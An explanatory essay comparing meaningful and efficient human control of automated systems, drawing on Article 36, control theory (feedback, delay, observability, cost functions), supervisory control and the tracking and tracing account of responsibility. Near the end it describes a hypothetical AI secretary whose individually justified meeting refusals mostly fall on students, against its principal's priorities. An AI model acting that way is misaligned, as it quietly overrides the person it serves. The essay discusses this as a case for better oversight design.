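# Meaningful human control and efficient human control: why the first asks more of system design

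## What do "effective" and "meaningful" human control mean?

Meaningful human control is a principle in the ethics, law and engineering of automated systems. Its supporters want human control over these systems to respond to the relevant human reasons, and they want there to be someone who can properly be held responsible for what a system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and has since spread to cars, medicine and other fields where software acts with some independence. Engineering has an older and narrower idea of control, in which a person controls a machine well if it does what the person wants, quickly and with few resources.

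In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) use two dogs to illustrate the difference between effective and meaningful control. A drug dealer has effective control of his attack dog, which attacks and, presumably, stops when he wants it to. A police officer with a well selected and well trained dog can also control it effectively, and they consider the officer's control meaningful as well.

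The example is brief and shows less than it seems to. If the dealer's dog mauls somebody, the dealer is clearly to blame, because he gave the command and knew what the dog would do. The problem with his control must be that the dog responds only to his reasons and to nobody else's, least of all the victim's. Flemisch and colleagues come close to this point later, when they call meaningful control relative: a system can be under meaningful control with respect to some people while others find its behaviour unacceptable.

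The police dog example is the better guide to responsibility. One card in Principles into Practice, a training tool for people who develop AI for the UK's Ministry of Defence, describes a police dog that acts out of character because its surroundings change unexpectedly. The handler may have done nothing wrong. But if the change was entirely predictable, or the dog was poorly trained or mistreated, the handler might be fully responsible. Much of the handler's control therefore lies in what happened before the dog was released, and measuring how fast the dog obeys would miss this.

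### Control, effectiveness and efficiency

Flemisch and colleagues define control as having enough influence on a situation that it develops or stays the way the controlling agent prefers. Influence counts as control only when it passes a threshold. A passenger who shouts directions influences the car but doesn't control it, and a driver sliding on black ice with the wheel turned hard has influence at best. Under this definition, "good" and "bad" outcomes are relative to whoever is in control. The agent also needs some ability to perceive and act, and in harder cases to reason and learn. It needs some autonomy too, because an agent overwhelmed by other forces is no longer in control.

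Control usually works through a control loop, in which an agent senses a state, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this, as does a driver keeping a car in its lane. Each action changes what the agent senses next. Engineers call this feedback, and they call control that uses it closed-loop control. Open-loop control has no feedback. A person throwing a spear, an example Flemisch and colleagues also use, cannot correct its path after releasing it and so can control it only through aim.

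Human control is effective when a person's influence on a system reliably brings about the result that the person aims at. Control engineers measure efficiency with a cost function, a formula that adds up error, delay and effort, and look for the controller with the lowest total. If one driver gets a car into a narrow parking space in a single sweep and another needs six corrections and burns out the clutch, both are effective but only the first is efficient. Control can also be efficient without being effective. If the formula weights effort very heavily, a ship's autopilot may use the rudder so little that the ship wanders off course, which gives a low total but is no use to the captain. Neither term covers whether the car should be in that space, or who is responsible for scraping the door of the car next to it.

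The literature often treats efficiency and effectiveness as interchangeable. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish review why people want human control over military AI. They report that one group of researchers cites the "efficiency" of operations and another cites military "effectiveness", and they classify both as operational concerns. Grouping them is harmless for many purposes, but the distinction matters here because the claim that meaningful control requires more than efficiency is much easier to defend than the claim that it requires more than effectiveness.

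### In, on and over the loop

People often describe the human role in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the usual definitions for weapons. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. Engineers call the on-the-loop arrangement supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes while an automated system does the task.

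"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses the term for a supervisor who can take over when the AI meets something unexpected, as a driver can with GPS navigation. Most writers would call that "on the loop". In Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, the person over the loop has strategic oversight without fine control, and may have less information and less power to intervene than someone on the loop.

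The same card includes a case that is hard to classify under any of these labels. The AMRAAM is an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot picks up a radar track, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a preset volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the track again and calculates the intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to fire but out of it for the guidance, so the label depends on which of these the loop is taken to cover.

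Being in the loop also does not guarantee a person any power. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons as fully autonomous even with a person technically on the loop, because supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of it. Nathan Wood, of the Hamburg University of Technology, has argued that a system with nobody on the loop can still be under meaningful human control, through limits that people set beforehand. These views are compatible, and both imply that a person's position relative to the loop does not determine the quality of control.

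### Where the two notions came from

The engineering notion of control goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose *Cybernetics* (1948) made feedback the core of a general science of control in animals and machines. Mathematicians, psychologists, anthropologists, engineers and economists debated the new science at the Macy conferences between 1946 and 1953, and control engineering grew out of it. Human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, examined control from the pilot's point of view. On the Cooper-Harper scale of 1969, test pilots rate an aircraft's handling on ten points, starting with the question "Is it controllable?" and then considering how well it performs and how hard they have to work. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recounts how autopilots and fly-by-wire then changed the pilot's job from operating the machine to adjusting its parameters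 and setting its limits. Both before and after this change, someone else decided the purpose of the flight.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a different source, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, makes this attribution in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law credits the group's head, Richard Moyes, personally.

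Article 36 added the word "meaningful" because a promise of human control alone might not rule out any weapon. Britain's government had already made such a promise. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control", and a Foreign Office minister spoke the same month of "effective control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human setting some parameters of its mission, and that this was clearly not enough.

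In 2013, the group Article 36 asked for human control over each individual attack and listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. A weapon that reliably hit whatever its commander wanted destroyed could be under effective control in the engineering sense without meeting any of the three requirements.

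The list left much open, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law faults Article 36 for supplying little detail afterwards. UNIDIR observed that "meaningful" is subjective and that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether the control was over an attack, a weapon, or only the weapon's critical functions. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others thought reliable and predictable design could be enough. This vagueness probably helped the phrase spread. Diplomats took it up in treaty talks on autonomous weapons, and in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a theory with two conditions, roughly that a system responds to the relevant moral reasons (tracking) and that its behaviour leads back to a person who properly understands it (tracing). Liu and Xu credit the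 concept to these two philosophers in one place and, correctly, to Article 36 in another.

Researchers have since applied the phrase to automated driving, medical diagnosis, court decisions and hiring. It is now also used for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, tells organisations in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* to build meaningful human control into the life cycle of such agents, but concedes that continuous human oversight of all the agents' work becomes impractical at scale.

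### The split between law and performance

In a 2019 paper for NATO, Boardman and Butcher sorted the reasons for wanting human control into two groups. In their usage, meaningful human control concerns compliance with law and morality, while effective human control concerns performance and reducing risk. They warned that attention to only one can damage the other.

A ship's gun may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. If an officer must approve each shot but has two seconds and no independent view of the target, the ship is more likely to sink, and the approval is worth little as a moral safeguard, even though the rule appears to serve morality and law. Removing everything that slows a decision from the officer's display would let the gun fire in time, but the officer approving the shots could not tell a missile from an airliner. Boardman and McNeish report the term "nominal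 human control" for the officer's position. It describes a person whose presence satisfies a policy, or who serves as a moral crumple zone (someone who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control), but who lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect what happens.

Boardman and Butcher therefore preferred "appropriate human control" as an umbrella term. It covers both aims, so a designer who pursues one must also consider the other. It also fits their view that control comes in degrees, along six dimensions such as freedom of choice and time to decide, and that different systems need different amounts. But their description of human control, as the ability to make timely, informed choices that enable "the best possible operational outcomes", strongly favours the effective aim. Governments also already favoured the word "appropriate". A 2012 US directive, for example,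 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People cannot tell from the word alone which aim a speaker has in mind, and anyone who wants to know what the moral aim requires of a designer has to separate the two again.

### The claim about system design

Boardman is also a co-author of the chapter with the dogs, in which Flemisch and colleagues apply this distinction to engineering. In the closing pages, they make their central claim that meaningful human control goes beyond the efficient system control of traditional control theory and "puts more demands on the system design than just looking for efficiency". The next sentence compares meaningful control with effectiveness instead, saying "Meaningful means more than effectiveness." They then discuss effectiveness and end by calling effective systems and meaningful control "two sides of one coin".

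Switching between "efficient" and "effective" combines a modest claim with a bold one. The modest claim is that meaningful control requires more than efficient control. A cost function of error, delay and effort contains only what somebody wrote into it, so it would be surprising if meaningful control required nothing further. It is harder to show that meaningful control requires more than effective control, because an operator may already need to understand the system, know its limits and have time to think in order to get the right result reliably when surprises keep occurring. Article 36 asked for much of this under the heading of information. On this reading, meaningful control might add little to effective control apart from accountability.

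Comparing effective and meaningful control to two sides of a coin does not help much either, because effectiveness seems to be part of meaningful control, while neither side of a coin is part of the other. The dealer example shows that control can be effective without being meaningful. The reverse seems impossible on the paper's own terms, since it reserves meaningful control for people with enough ability, autonomy and authority to control the situation.

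The chapter offers little support for this claim. Flemisch and colleagues build a map with critical situations at the centre and ever larger layers around them, from the single operator through organisations and societies to the planet, and they draw links between ability, authority, autonomy, control and accountability. NATO's Science and Technology Organization used the model in a January 2026 report, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The map makes it plausible that meaningful control has more ingredients than efficient control, but it does not establish that system designers must supply the extra ones. Lawyers, trainers and commanders might supply them around a machine that engineers had built for efficiency alone. Flemisch and colleagues write only that "it becomes increasingly clear", and they do not compare two designs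 of one system, one for each kind of control, to find out which requirements differ.

A proper test would look for a feature of the machine itself, such as a display, a record or a limit on where it may operate, that meaningful control requires but that no one who cared only about error, delay and effort would include. A control engineer can answer any such example by adding the moral demand to the cost function. If the machine should spare bystanders, for instance, harm to them becomes one more quantity to control efficiently. The strength of this answer depends on what a cost function can represent and on what control theory assumes about the person at the controls.

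## What does control theory ask of a human controller?

Control theory is the mathematics of feedback, and its methods apply equally to a thermostat, an autopilot and a pilot. McRuer and Krendel (1974) recount in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* that the British engineer Arnold Tustin applied it to people during the Second World War by studying how gunners steered a power-driven gun. He hoped to find that their response was roughly proportional to the error they saw, because engineers already had a well-developed theory for machines that respond this way. This largely proved true, and what engineers now expect of a person at the controls grew out of his work.

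### The loop in symbols

Suppose a person holds a drone over a landing mark with a joystick that sets its sideways speed. The state, x, is the drone's distance from the mark in metres. The target, r, is zero, and the error is e = r − x. The action, u, is the speed the person commands. Wind adds a disturbance, d. The state then changes at the rate

x′ = u + d

If the person always commands a speed proportional to the error, so that u = Ke, the loop closes and the equation becomes x′ = −Kx + d. K is the gain, or the strength of the correction. With a gain of 1 per second, a two-metre error leads to a command of two metres per second back towards the mark. A steady wind of half a metre per second will hold the drone half a metre from the mark, where the correction balances the wind. With a gain of 5 per second, the offset shrinks to ten centimetres, so anyone who wants small errors will want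 a high gain.

Most systems need more than one number to describe them. Engineers write

x′ = Ax + Bu + d,  y = Cx

where x is now a list of numbers. The matrix A describes how the state develops by itself, B how actions change it, and C which parts of it the sensors report. The measurement y is all that the controller receives.

A system is stable if it settles back after a disturbance. A linear system without delay is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of its matrix A has a negative real part. Eigenvalues are, roughly, the growth rates of the system's natural motions, and a motion with a negative growth rate dies away. Feedback of the form u = −Kx changes the matrix from A to A − BK, so the choice of K can stabilize a machine that would topple by itself or destabilize one that was steady.

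A system is controllable if some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. To test this, engineers place the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side, where n is the number of state variables, and check whether the combined matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which an action immediately changes the state, and the columns of the later matrices are the directions in which the system then spreads that change.

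Observability is the matching property for measurement. Peet's *Modern Control Systems* calls a system without input observable if its output over a stretch of time is enough to work out its state at the start. To test for this, engineers stack C, CA and so on down to CAⁿ⁻¹ and again require rank n. If the matrix has rank n, they can build an observer, which FBSwiki's *Output Feedback* describes as a second dynamical system that estimates the state of the first from its inputs and outputs. If the rank is lower, someone who has only those inputs and outputs cannot work out some of the states.

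Whether a car in its lane is controllable and observable depends on its speed and its sensors. In a simple model, the two states are the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading, and the driver sets how fast the heading changes. Turning the wheel changes the heading, which then carries the car sideways as long as it is moving. The controllability matrix has rank 2 at any speed above zero and rank 1 at a standstill, so a driver cannot change a stationary car's position in the lane by steering. A sensor that reports only the distance from the centre is enough to observe a moving car, because the change in that distance reveals the heading. A compass alone is not enough, because its readings don't show where in the lane the car began.

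### Efficiency as a cost

The usual cost function for a linear system is

J = ∫(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x is the deviation from the target. The matrix Q holds the weights on errors, and R holds the weights on effort, such as fuel or rudder movement. For the drone, the expression inside the integral is qx² + ru², with one weight for error and one for effort. Because the error is squared, a two-metre error counts four times as much as a one-metre error. The integral adds up this expression over time, so a slow correction gives a higher J than a quick one that starts from the same error and uses similar effort. Efficient control, in this sense, means a low J.

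For the drone without wind or delay, the most efficient controller has a gain of K = √(q/r), so only the ratio of the weights matters. Someone who cares four times as much about error, relative to effort, should correct twice as hard. Caring mostly about effort leads to something like the idle ship's autopilot of the previous section. Each controller is the most efficient for its own weights, so comparing two controllers by J makes sense only after somebody has fixed q and r.

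Engineers have modelled people in the same way. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) describes a model in which the operator perceives a set of displayed quantities and acts to minimise a cost of this kind. It adds that such models mainly represent the operator's control behaviour and leave out the underlying physiology and psychology. A good fit therefore shows only that a person acts as if minimising J, and the person may care about something else.

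### How delay limits a person

The formula for the best gain assumes that the controller reacts at once, which people cannot do. If the drone's pilot responds to where the drone was τ seconds ago, the equation without wind is

x′(t) = −K·x(t−τ)

This loop is stable only if Kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, the drone swings from side to side forever, and any higher gain makes the swings grow. If the drone's position is x = cos(Kt), a delay of τ shifts the wave by Kτ = π/2, a quarter of a cycle, which turns the cosine into a sine. The pilot then commands a speed of −K·sin(Kt), which is the speed needed to keep the swing going.

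A delay of 0.3 seconds allows a gain of up to about 5.2 per second. A delay of 3 seconds, perhaps from a slow video link or from a person who has to look up, read a display and think, allows only about 0.52. A pilot who corrects with a gain of 1 will bring the drone back smoothly when the delay is 0.3 seconds. With the same gain and a 3-second delay, each correction arrives long after the drone has crossed the mark, so each swing takes it further away.

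McRuer and Krendel analyse the same equation and show that the loop oscillates once Kτ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, so the usable gain is lower still. With a 3-second delay, a pilot must keep the gain below about 0.12 to avoid oscillation, and the half-metre-per-second wind will then hold the drone about four metres off the mark. A skilled pilot would notice the offset and steer into the wind, but the delay would limit how quickly they could do so.

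Delay also limits what a designer can achieve with a cost function. The formula K = √(q/r) assumes an instant response. If a designer weights error more than about 27 times as heavily as effort, the formula gives a gain above 5.2, and a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds who used that gain would lose control of the drone. Control theory handles reaction time well, because an engineer can include the delay and solve the problem again, which gives a gentler controller and a higher value of the cost function.

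### The pilot as a component

Pilots long seemed too adaptable for such analysis. Well before the war, the British researchers Crowley and Skan argued that pilots would change their control laws from one aircraft to the next, perhaps without noticing. In the crossover model, which McRuer developed with colleagues, this adaptation is regular. Pilots adjust their behaviour to each machine so that pilot and machine together behave in nearly the same way each time.

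McRuer and Krendel illustrate this with tracking tasks in which a person watched an error on a screen and tried to cancel it with a small, stiff stick. When the stick set the speed of the controlled object, as in the drone example, the pilot's output looked like a scaled and delayed copy of the error. When the stick set the object's position directly, the person's output followed the accumulated error instead. When the stick set acceleration, the pilot had to anticipate and responded to how fast the error was changing. In each of these cases the combination obeyed approximately

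m′(t) = ω_c·e(t−τ)

where m is the system's output, e the error and ω_c the crossover frequency. This is the drone equation again, with ω_c as the gain. The output follows changes in the target that are much slower than the crossover frequency, and feedback does little about much faster ones.

In this model, if the target moves slowly enough, the mean squared error is about (ω_i/ω_c)²/3 times the target's mean squared movement, where ω_i is the highest frequency in that movement and ω_c is the crossover frequency. A pilot who doubles the crossover frequency therefore cuts the mean squared error to a quarter. Doing so also doubles the product of crossover frequency and delay, which must stay below π/2 for the loop to remain stable, so skilled tracking is a compromise between accuracy and stability.

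The delay depends on the machine. For one highly trained instructor pilot, it was about 0.14 seconds when the stick set speed and 0.43 seconds when it set acceleration, because anticipating takes time. It fell to 0.07 seconds when the controlled object was unstable. McRuer and Krendel estimated these figures by sliding one recorded trace over another until they matched, so the second decimal is not very reliable. The difference between the first two figures is still large, and the longer delay lowers the highest stable gain by about two thirds.

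McRuer and Krendel describe the pilot as an "active, sophisticated, and knowledgeable system component". One of their basic concepts is that adapting takes concentration, causes stress and leaves the pilot less able to cope with the unexpected. The simple model does not represent these effects directly. It describes a practised person who gives full attention to one task, and even then it cannot explain some random movement, which engineers call the remnant.

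Later researchers have loosened some of these restrictions. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) describes the crossover model and its extensions as fixed representations of a pilot in an unchanging control system, and proposes an adaptive model of a pilot working with a controller that also adapts. Some of this work still uses the crossover model as the standard for good behaviour. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), for example, the simulated pilot adjusts until pilot and aircraft together follow a reference based on the crossover model.

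### "Is it controllable?"

Low error can hide how hard a pilot is working, so aircraft designers also ask pilots about the effort. The US Army's Signal Corps demanded in 1907 that its flying machine be "at all times under perfect control and equilibrium", long before the Cooper-Harper scale, which Flemisch and colleagues call one of the first mentions of control in aviation. The scale added a disciplined way to find out whether an aircraft met such a demand.

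In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Cooper and Harper (1969) have the pilot rate an aircraft from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) by answering up to three questions. The first is whether the aircraft is controllable. If it isn't, it gets a 10. The second is whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload. If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. The third is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. The rating is 1 to 3 if it is and 4 to 6 if it isn't. The pilot picks the exact number from short descriptions of how much he must compensate for the aircraft's defects.

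"Controllable" has a stricter meaning here than in the rank test. An aircraft may pass that test, because some sequence of stick movements would bring it to any state, and still get a 10 because no human could make those movements in time. Cooper and Harper also define the word relative to the pilot's job. In their example, a fighter pilot can keep control of the aircraft only by giving it his complete attention. He controls it in a narrow sense, but if the mission gives him other duties, he may call it controllable only if he can keep control throughout without neglecting them.

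Cooper and Harper also explain why measuring performance cannot replace the pilot's judgement. A pilot can often fly a bad aircraft almost as precisely as a good one by working harder. The measured error barely changes, but the pilot has less capacity to take on other duties and plan ahead. An engineer could measure workload and put it into R, and Cooper and Harper encourage attempts to measure more, but in 1969 they thought it difficult, if not impossible, to measure all the important aspects of a pilot's performance, including mental effort. They also warn against doing arithmetic with the ratings, because nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

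Spare attention matters to the comparison between efficient and meaningful control because a pilot would need it to notice that something other than the tracking error had gone wrong. Engineers in this tradition already value it, though for the sake of the mission.

### From steering to supervising

A person with a 3-second delay cannot hold a drone steady in gusts, but an onboard computer can measure and correct its position many times a second. Engineers therefore have the computer keep the drone steady and let the person choose where it should hover. A delay in that choice makes the drone arrive later but does not make it unstable, as long as the person does not keep changing the instruction in response to old information. One purpose of this arrangement, called supervisory control, is to handle human delay by leaving people the decisions for which a few seconds matter little.

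Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, divide the supervisor's work into five functions. Someone who sends the drone to inspect a pipeline plans the route, instructs the computer, monitors the flight, intervenes if it goes wrong, and learns from the trip how to plan the next one. These functions form loops that run at different speeds, the fastest being monitoring with small adjustments. Intervening leads back to new instructions after a moderate interval, and learning leads back to planning after a long one. A later account of supervision from HFES, the professional society for human factors, lists diagnosing problems separately, between monitoring and intervening.

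The trade-off between gain and delay also applies to human supervisors. Sheridan and Hennessy describe supervisors who act too seldom or too weakly to keep up with a system's drift, and others who act so often or so forcefully that they make the system unstable. They connect the first failure with too much trust and the second with too little. When feedback is slow, a supervisor may not know how large a correction to make.

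Some systems give a human little chance to correct them during operation. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, which Flemisch and colleagues discuss as a failure of control, automated traders helped set off a fall in the stock market too fast and too large for people to manage. A human who approved or stopped individual trades would have had the same problem as the pilot with the 3-second delay, but much worse. Regulators responded by adding rules that are set before trading starts.

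AI agents raise a similar problem even when no single action is especially fast. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies Sheridan's functions to an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approves every message, she gains nothing by using the agent. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may find out too late that it has disclosed something confidential. Monitoring is also the function people perform worst over time, because their attention drifts. The paper concludes that she must exercise much of her control by planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards, and that the agent must hand decisions back to her under certain conditions.

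Between those hand-backs, her control during a run is open-loop, like the spear throw in the previous section. She closes the loop only when she reviews the results. The scheme works for errors that she can foresee or that can wait until the next run to be corrected, but an email to the wrong journalist may be neither.

### The bystander the sensors miss

Slowness is one limit on a controller, and missing information is another. Consider a robot arm with two states. The first, x₁, is its distance from its working position. The second, x₂, is the presence of a bystander, a number that is high when someone stands next to the arm and falls as they walk away. Assume the two are independent, so that neither affects how the other develops, and that the only sensor reads the arm's position:

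A = [a₁ 0; 0 a₂],  C = [1 0]

The semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. The product CA is [a₁ 0], so the observability matrix has the rows [1 0] and [a₁ 0]. Its second column is all zeros, so its rank is 1, but full observability requires rank 2. The output is the same whether or not the bystander is there. No controller, human or automatic, can respond to the bystander using only this output, however fast or clever it is.

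Tests of the arm's performance would not expose the gap. MIT's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) compares two models that show why. One has a single state, and the other has an extra state that the input affects but that does not appear in the output. Both produce the same output for the same input, so an engineer who sees only the input and output cannot tell which system they are testing.

The result depends on the assumption of independence. If the bystander leaned on the arm and slowed it, the zero at the top right of A would become nonzero, the rank would rise to 2, and the controller could in principle infer from the arm's motion that someone was there. A camera would be a better way to detect the bystander. Engineers use observability to decide what to measure, and IEEE, the engineers' association, gives power systems and battery management as fields where they do this. The theory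 is therefore good at revealing that a controller can't detect a bystander, provided the bystander is included among the states.

The controller still cannot detect the bystander if the designer adds the bystander to the cost function. A large weight on x₂ raises J when somebody is near, but the controller receives the same signal whether or not anyone is there, so it cannot act differently. At most, the designer can make the arm cautious all the time in case someone is near.

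The camera is not enough by itself either. Suppose the arm now measures both states, but Q has separate weights for x₁ and x₂ and no term connecting them. Since the arm's motors cannot move the bystander, nothing they do changes the x₂ part of the cost, and the most efficient controller will not respond to the bystander. It responds only if the cost also contains a term such as 2q₁₂x₁x₂, which makes the cost of the arm's position depend on x₂. With a positive q₁₂, the cost of the two states is lowest at x₁ = −(q₁₂/q₁)x₂, where q₁ is the weight on the arm's own error, so the controller moves the arm away from the bystander. Someone has to decide both to install the camera and to include that term.

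Even full rank is a modest guarantee for a human controller, because the test in its basic form assumes noiseless measurements and allows unlimited calculation. A column of figures might contain everything needed to infer that a person is near the arm, but an operator with two seconds to act could not work it out.

### Where the target and the weights come from

This framework covers much of what people want from human control. Too little time to decide is a delay, a missing view of the target area is a failure of observability, and engineers can at least try to include fatigue in the cost function. Article 36's demand for adequate information is partly a demand about C, the matrix that determines what the controller can observe. A designer who cared only about efficiency, but accounted for human reaction time, would already reject many bad arrangements, including the officer with two seconds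 to approve a shot and no independent view.

Before calculating anything, someone must choose the target, decide which facts about the world count as states, pick the sensors and set Q and R, because the equations cannot supply these choices. In the pilot experiments, as McRuer and Krendel explain, the instructions or the mission established the standard of performance that the pilot would use. That is sensible in an experiment, where the purpose is to cancel an error on a screen and nobody involved has a different purpose.

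Formal control design, Sheridan and Hennessy wrote, requires equations for the process and a numerical statement of how good each result is. Human supervision falls short of this partly because "there are usually as many 'objective functions' as there are people", and people can state theirs only in vague terms. Engineers in 1984 believed that human supervisors were far better than computers at handling non-routine events in most complex processes, and Sheridan and Hennessy attributed this partly to the difficulty of quantifying the criteria. Computers have improved enormously since, but that does not settle whose criteria to use. Sheridan and Hennessy also held that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the human must remain able to set new subgoals.

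An engineer can combine two people's cost functions, J₁ and J₂, by minimising λJ₁ + (1−λ)J₂, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each λ gives a definite answer, but λ is another weight that the two people may disagree about.

Cooper and Harper describe an airline pilot who evaluated aircraft in a test programme for airliners. He rated some of them 5 or 6 for the landing approach, which on the scale meant that they were acceptable for their intended use. He later said that his airline would accept nothing worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper saw no contradiction, because he had given the ratings as a pilot and was later speaking from the standpoint of airline management.

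## What must be added before control counts as meaningful?

Control theory does not specify which considerations a system ought to respond to or who should answer for what the system does. Philosophers have long worked on the related problem of what kind of control over an act makes a person morally responsible for it. An influential theory of meaningful human control applies one of their answers to machines.

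### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done anything else. In one of their examples, a woman turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go any other way, the instructor beside her would have taken over and turned right anyway. But the instructor never touched the wheel, so the turn was the woman's own doing.

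According to Fischer and Ravizza, an agent has guidance control over an act when the process that leads to it, such as deliberation or habit, is the agent's own and is responsive to reasons. They call this process a mechanism. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) divides responsiveness into two parts. The mechanism must lead the agent to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and to act on them in some. An addict with an irresistible craving has good reasons to stop but cannot act on them, and so lacks the control that responsibility requires. Someone who knows she should pay her electricity bill but spends the money on shoes is responsible for ignoring her reasons, because her mechanism can respond to reasons. She would have paid if the company had threatened to cut her off that day.

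Flemisch and colleagues explain guidance control with a drunk driver who causes an accident. When he crashes, he is too drunk to perceive the road properly or do anything else, yet he is to blame because he chose to drink knowing that he would have to drive. The example fits the theory less neatly than the dual-control car does, because alcohol has disabled the driver's mechanism by the time of the crash, so he has no guidance control then. He had it at the bar, and he is responsible for the crash because of what he did there. In automation, too, a person who supervises a fast machine may be unable to change anything in the last second, so it matters what that person, or an engineer years earlier, did while there was still a choice.

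### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this account by broadening what counts as the mechanism. When an automated car turns right, the mechanism behind the turn includes cameras, software, perhaps a driver, and decisions that engineers made long before. This whole mechanism must respond to reasons (the tracking condition), and some person must relate to it roughly as people relate to their own deliberation (the tracing condition). The two conditions are meant to prevent responsibility gaps, which are harms for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility.

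In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) describe tracking as one of the two conditions. To meet it, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They compare this to a thermometer, which tracks only temperature because its mercury rises and falls with temperature but not with humidity.

The test for tracking is counterfactual, which means that it concerns what would happen if things were different. In the formulation of Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if and only if a different reason would have led to different behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use conditionals in the style of the philosopher Robert Nozick to make this precise. If R is a reason that calls for the behaviour B, the system tracks R when, other things being equal,

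- if R held, the system would do B, and
- if R did not hold, the system would not do B.

Let R be a child standing near the road, and let B be slowing down. A car that drives slowly on every street meets the first requirement but not the second, because it would drive slowly without the child too. A car that slows down only at zebra crossings looks better, but it may be responding to the road markings rather than to children. To check, testers would have to place a child where there is no crossing, and then try a crossing with no child. An accident-free record cannot replace this test, because the car may never have met a child.

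The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects be traceable to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it. According to Veluwenkamp, this person must have the mental and physical capacities that the role requires, and must be aware of having the role and of the responsibility that comes with it. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules does not qualify, though the condition can still be met by a designer who is far from the road.

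A system can meet either condition without the other. A car might learn from millions of recorded trips to treat pedestrians well, although nobody understands how it does this or when it might stop. It would meet only the tracking condition. An engineer might understand exactly why a car ignores pedestrians at night and sell it anyway. A court could easily identify who was to blame, but few people would call the control meaningful. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe both conditions as necessary, so control is not meaningful if either is missing, although meeting both does not strictly prove that control is meaningful.

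### Proximal and distal reasons

Most acts have more than one reason behind them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) imagine a car that steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving to get home, wants to get home to go to bed early, and wants to be rested so that she can do her job well. They arrange such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and closer to the act in time, and distal reasons lie further back, but there is no exact boundary. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) interprets the scale in engineering terms, so that distal reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy and proximal reasons explain how it carries the strategy out. The scale also covers people, from the driver near the proximal end to society, with its norms and values, near the distal end.

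A self-driving car can respond well to every proximal reason and still ignore a distal one. Baum and colleagues report an example from Mecacci in which the car slows, merges and yields whenever it should but ignores the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. Such a car might choose a fast country road over a safer motorway and overtake whenever the gap was just long enough, braking perfectly each time. An engineer who measured stopping distances and lane position would find nothing wrong. Applying the counterfactual test to the distal reason would reveal the fault. The tester tells the car on one trip that the driver is in a hurry and on the next that she is not, then checks whether the route and the overtaking change.

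With AI agents, the failure can build up over many small decisions. Baum and colleagues describe a week in which their research leader's AI secretary declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a decent reason, such as a slot already taken or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, and the research leader considers supervising students one of her main duties. She could check any single refusal and approve of it, so she would notice the problem only by looking at the whole week with that duty in mind.

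### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons. On a common view, a motivating reason is the belief and desire from which a person acts, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In Veluwenkamp's example, a woman takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain. She has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason. People can make this kind of mistake about both proximal and distal reasons.

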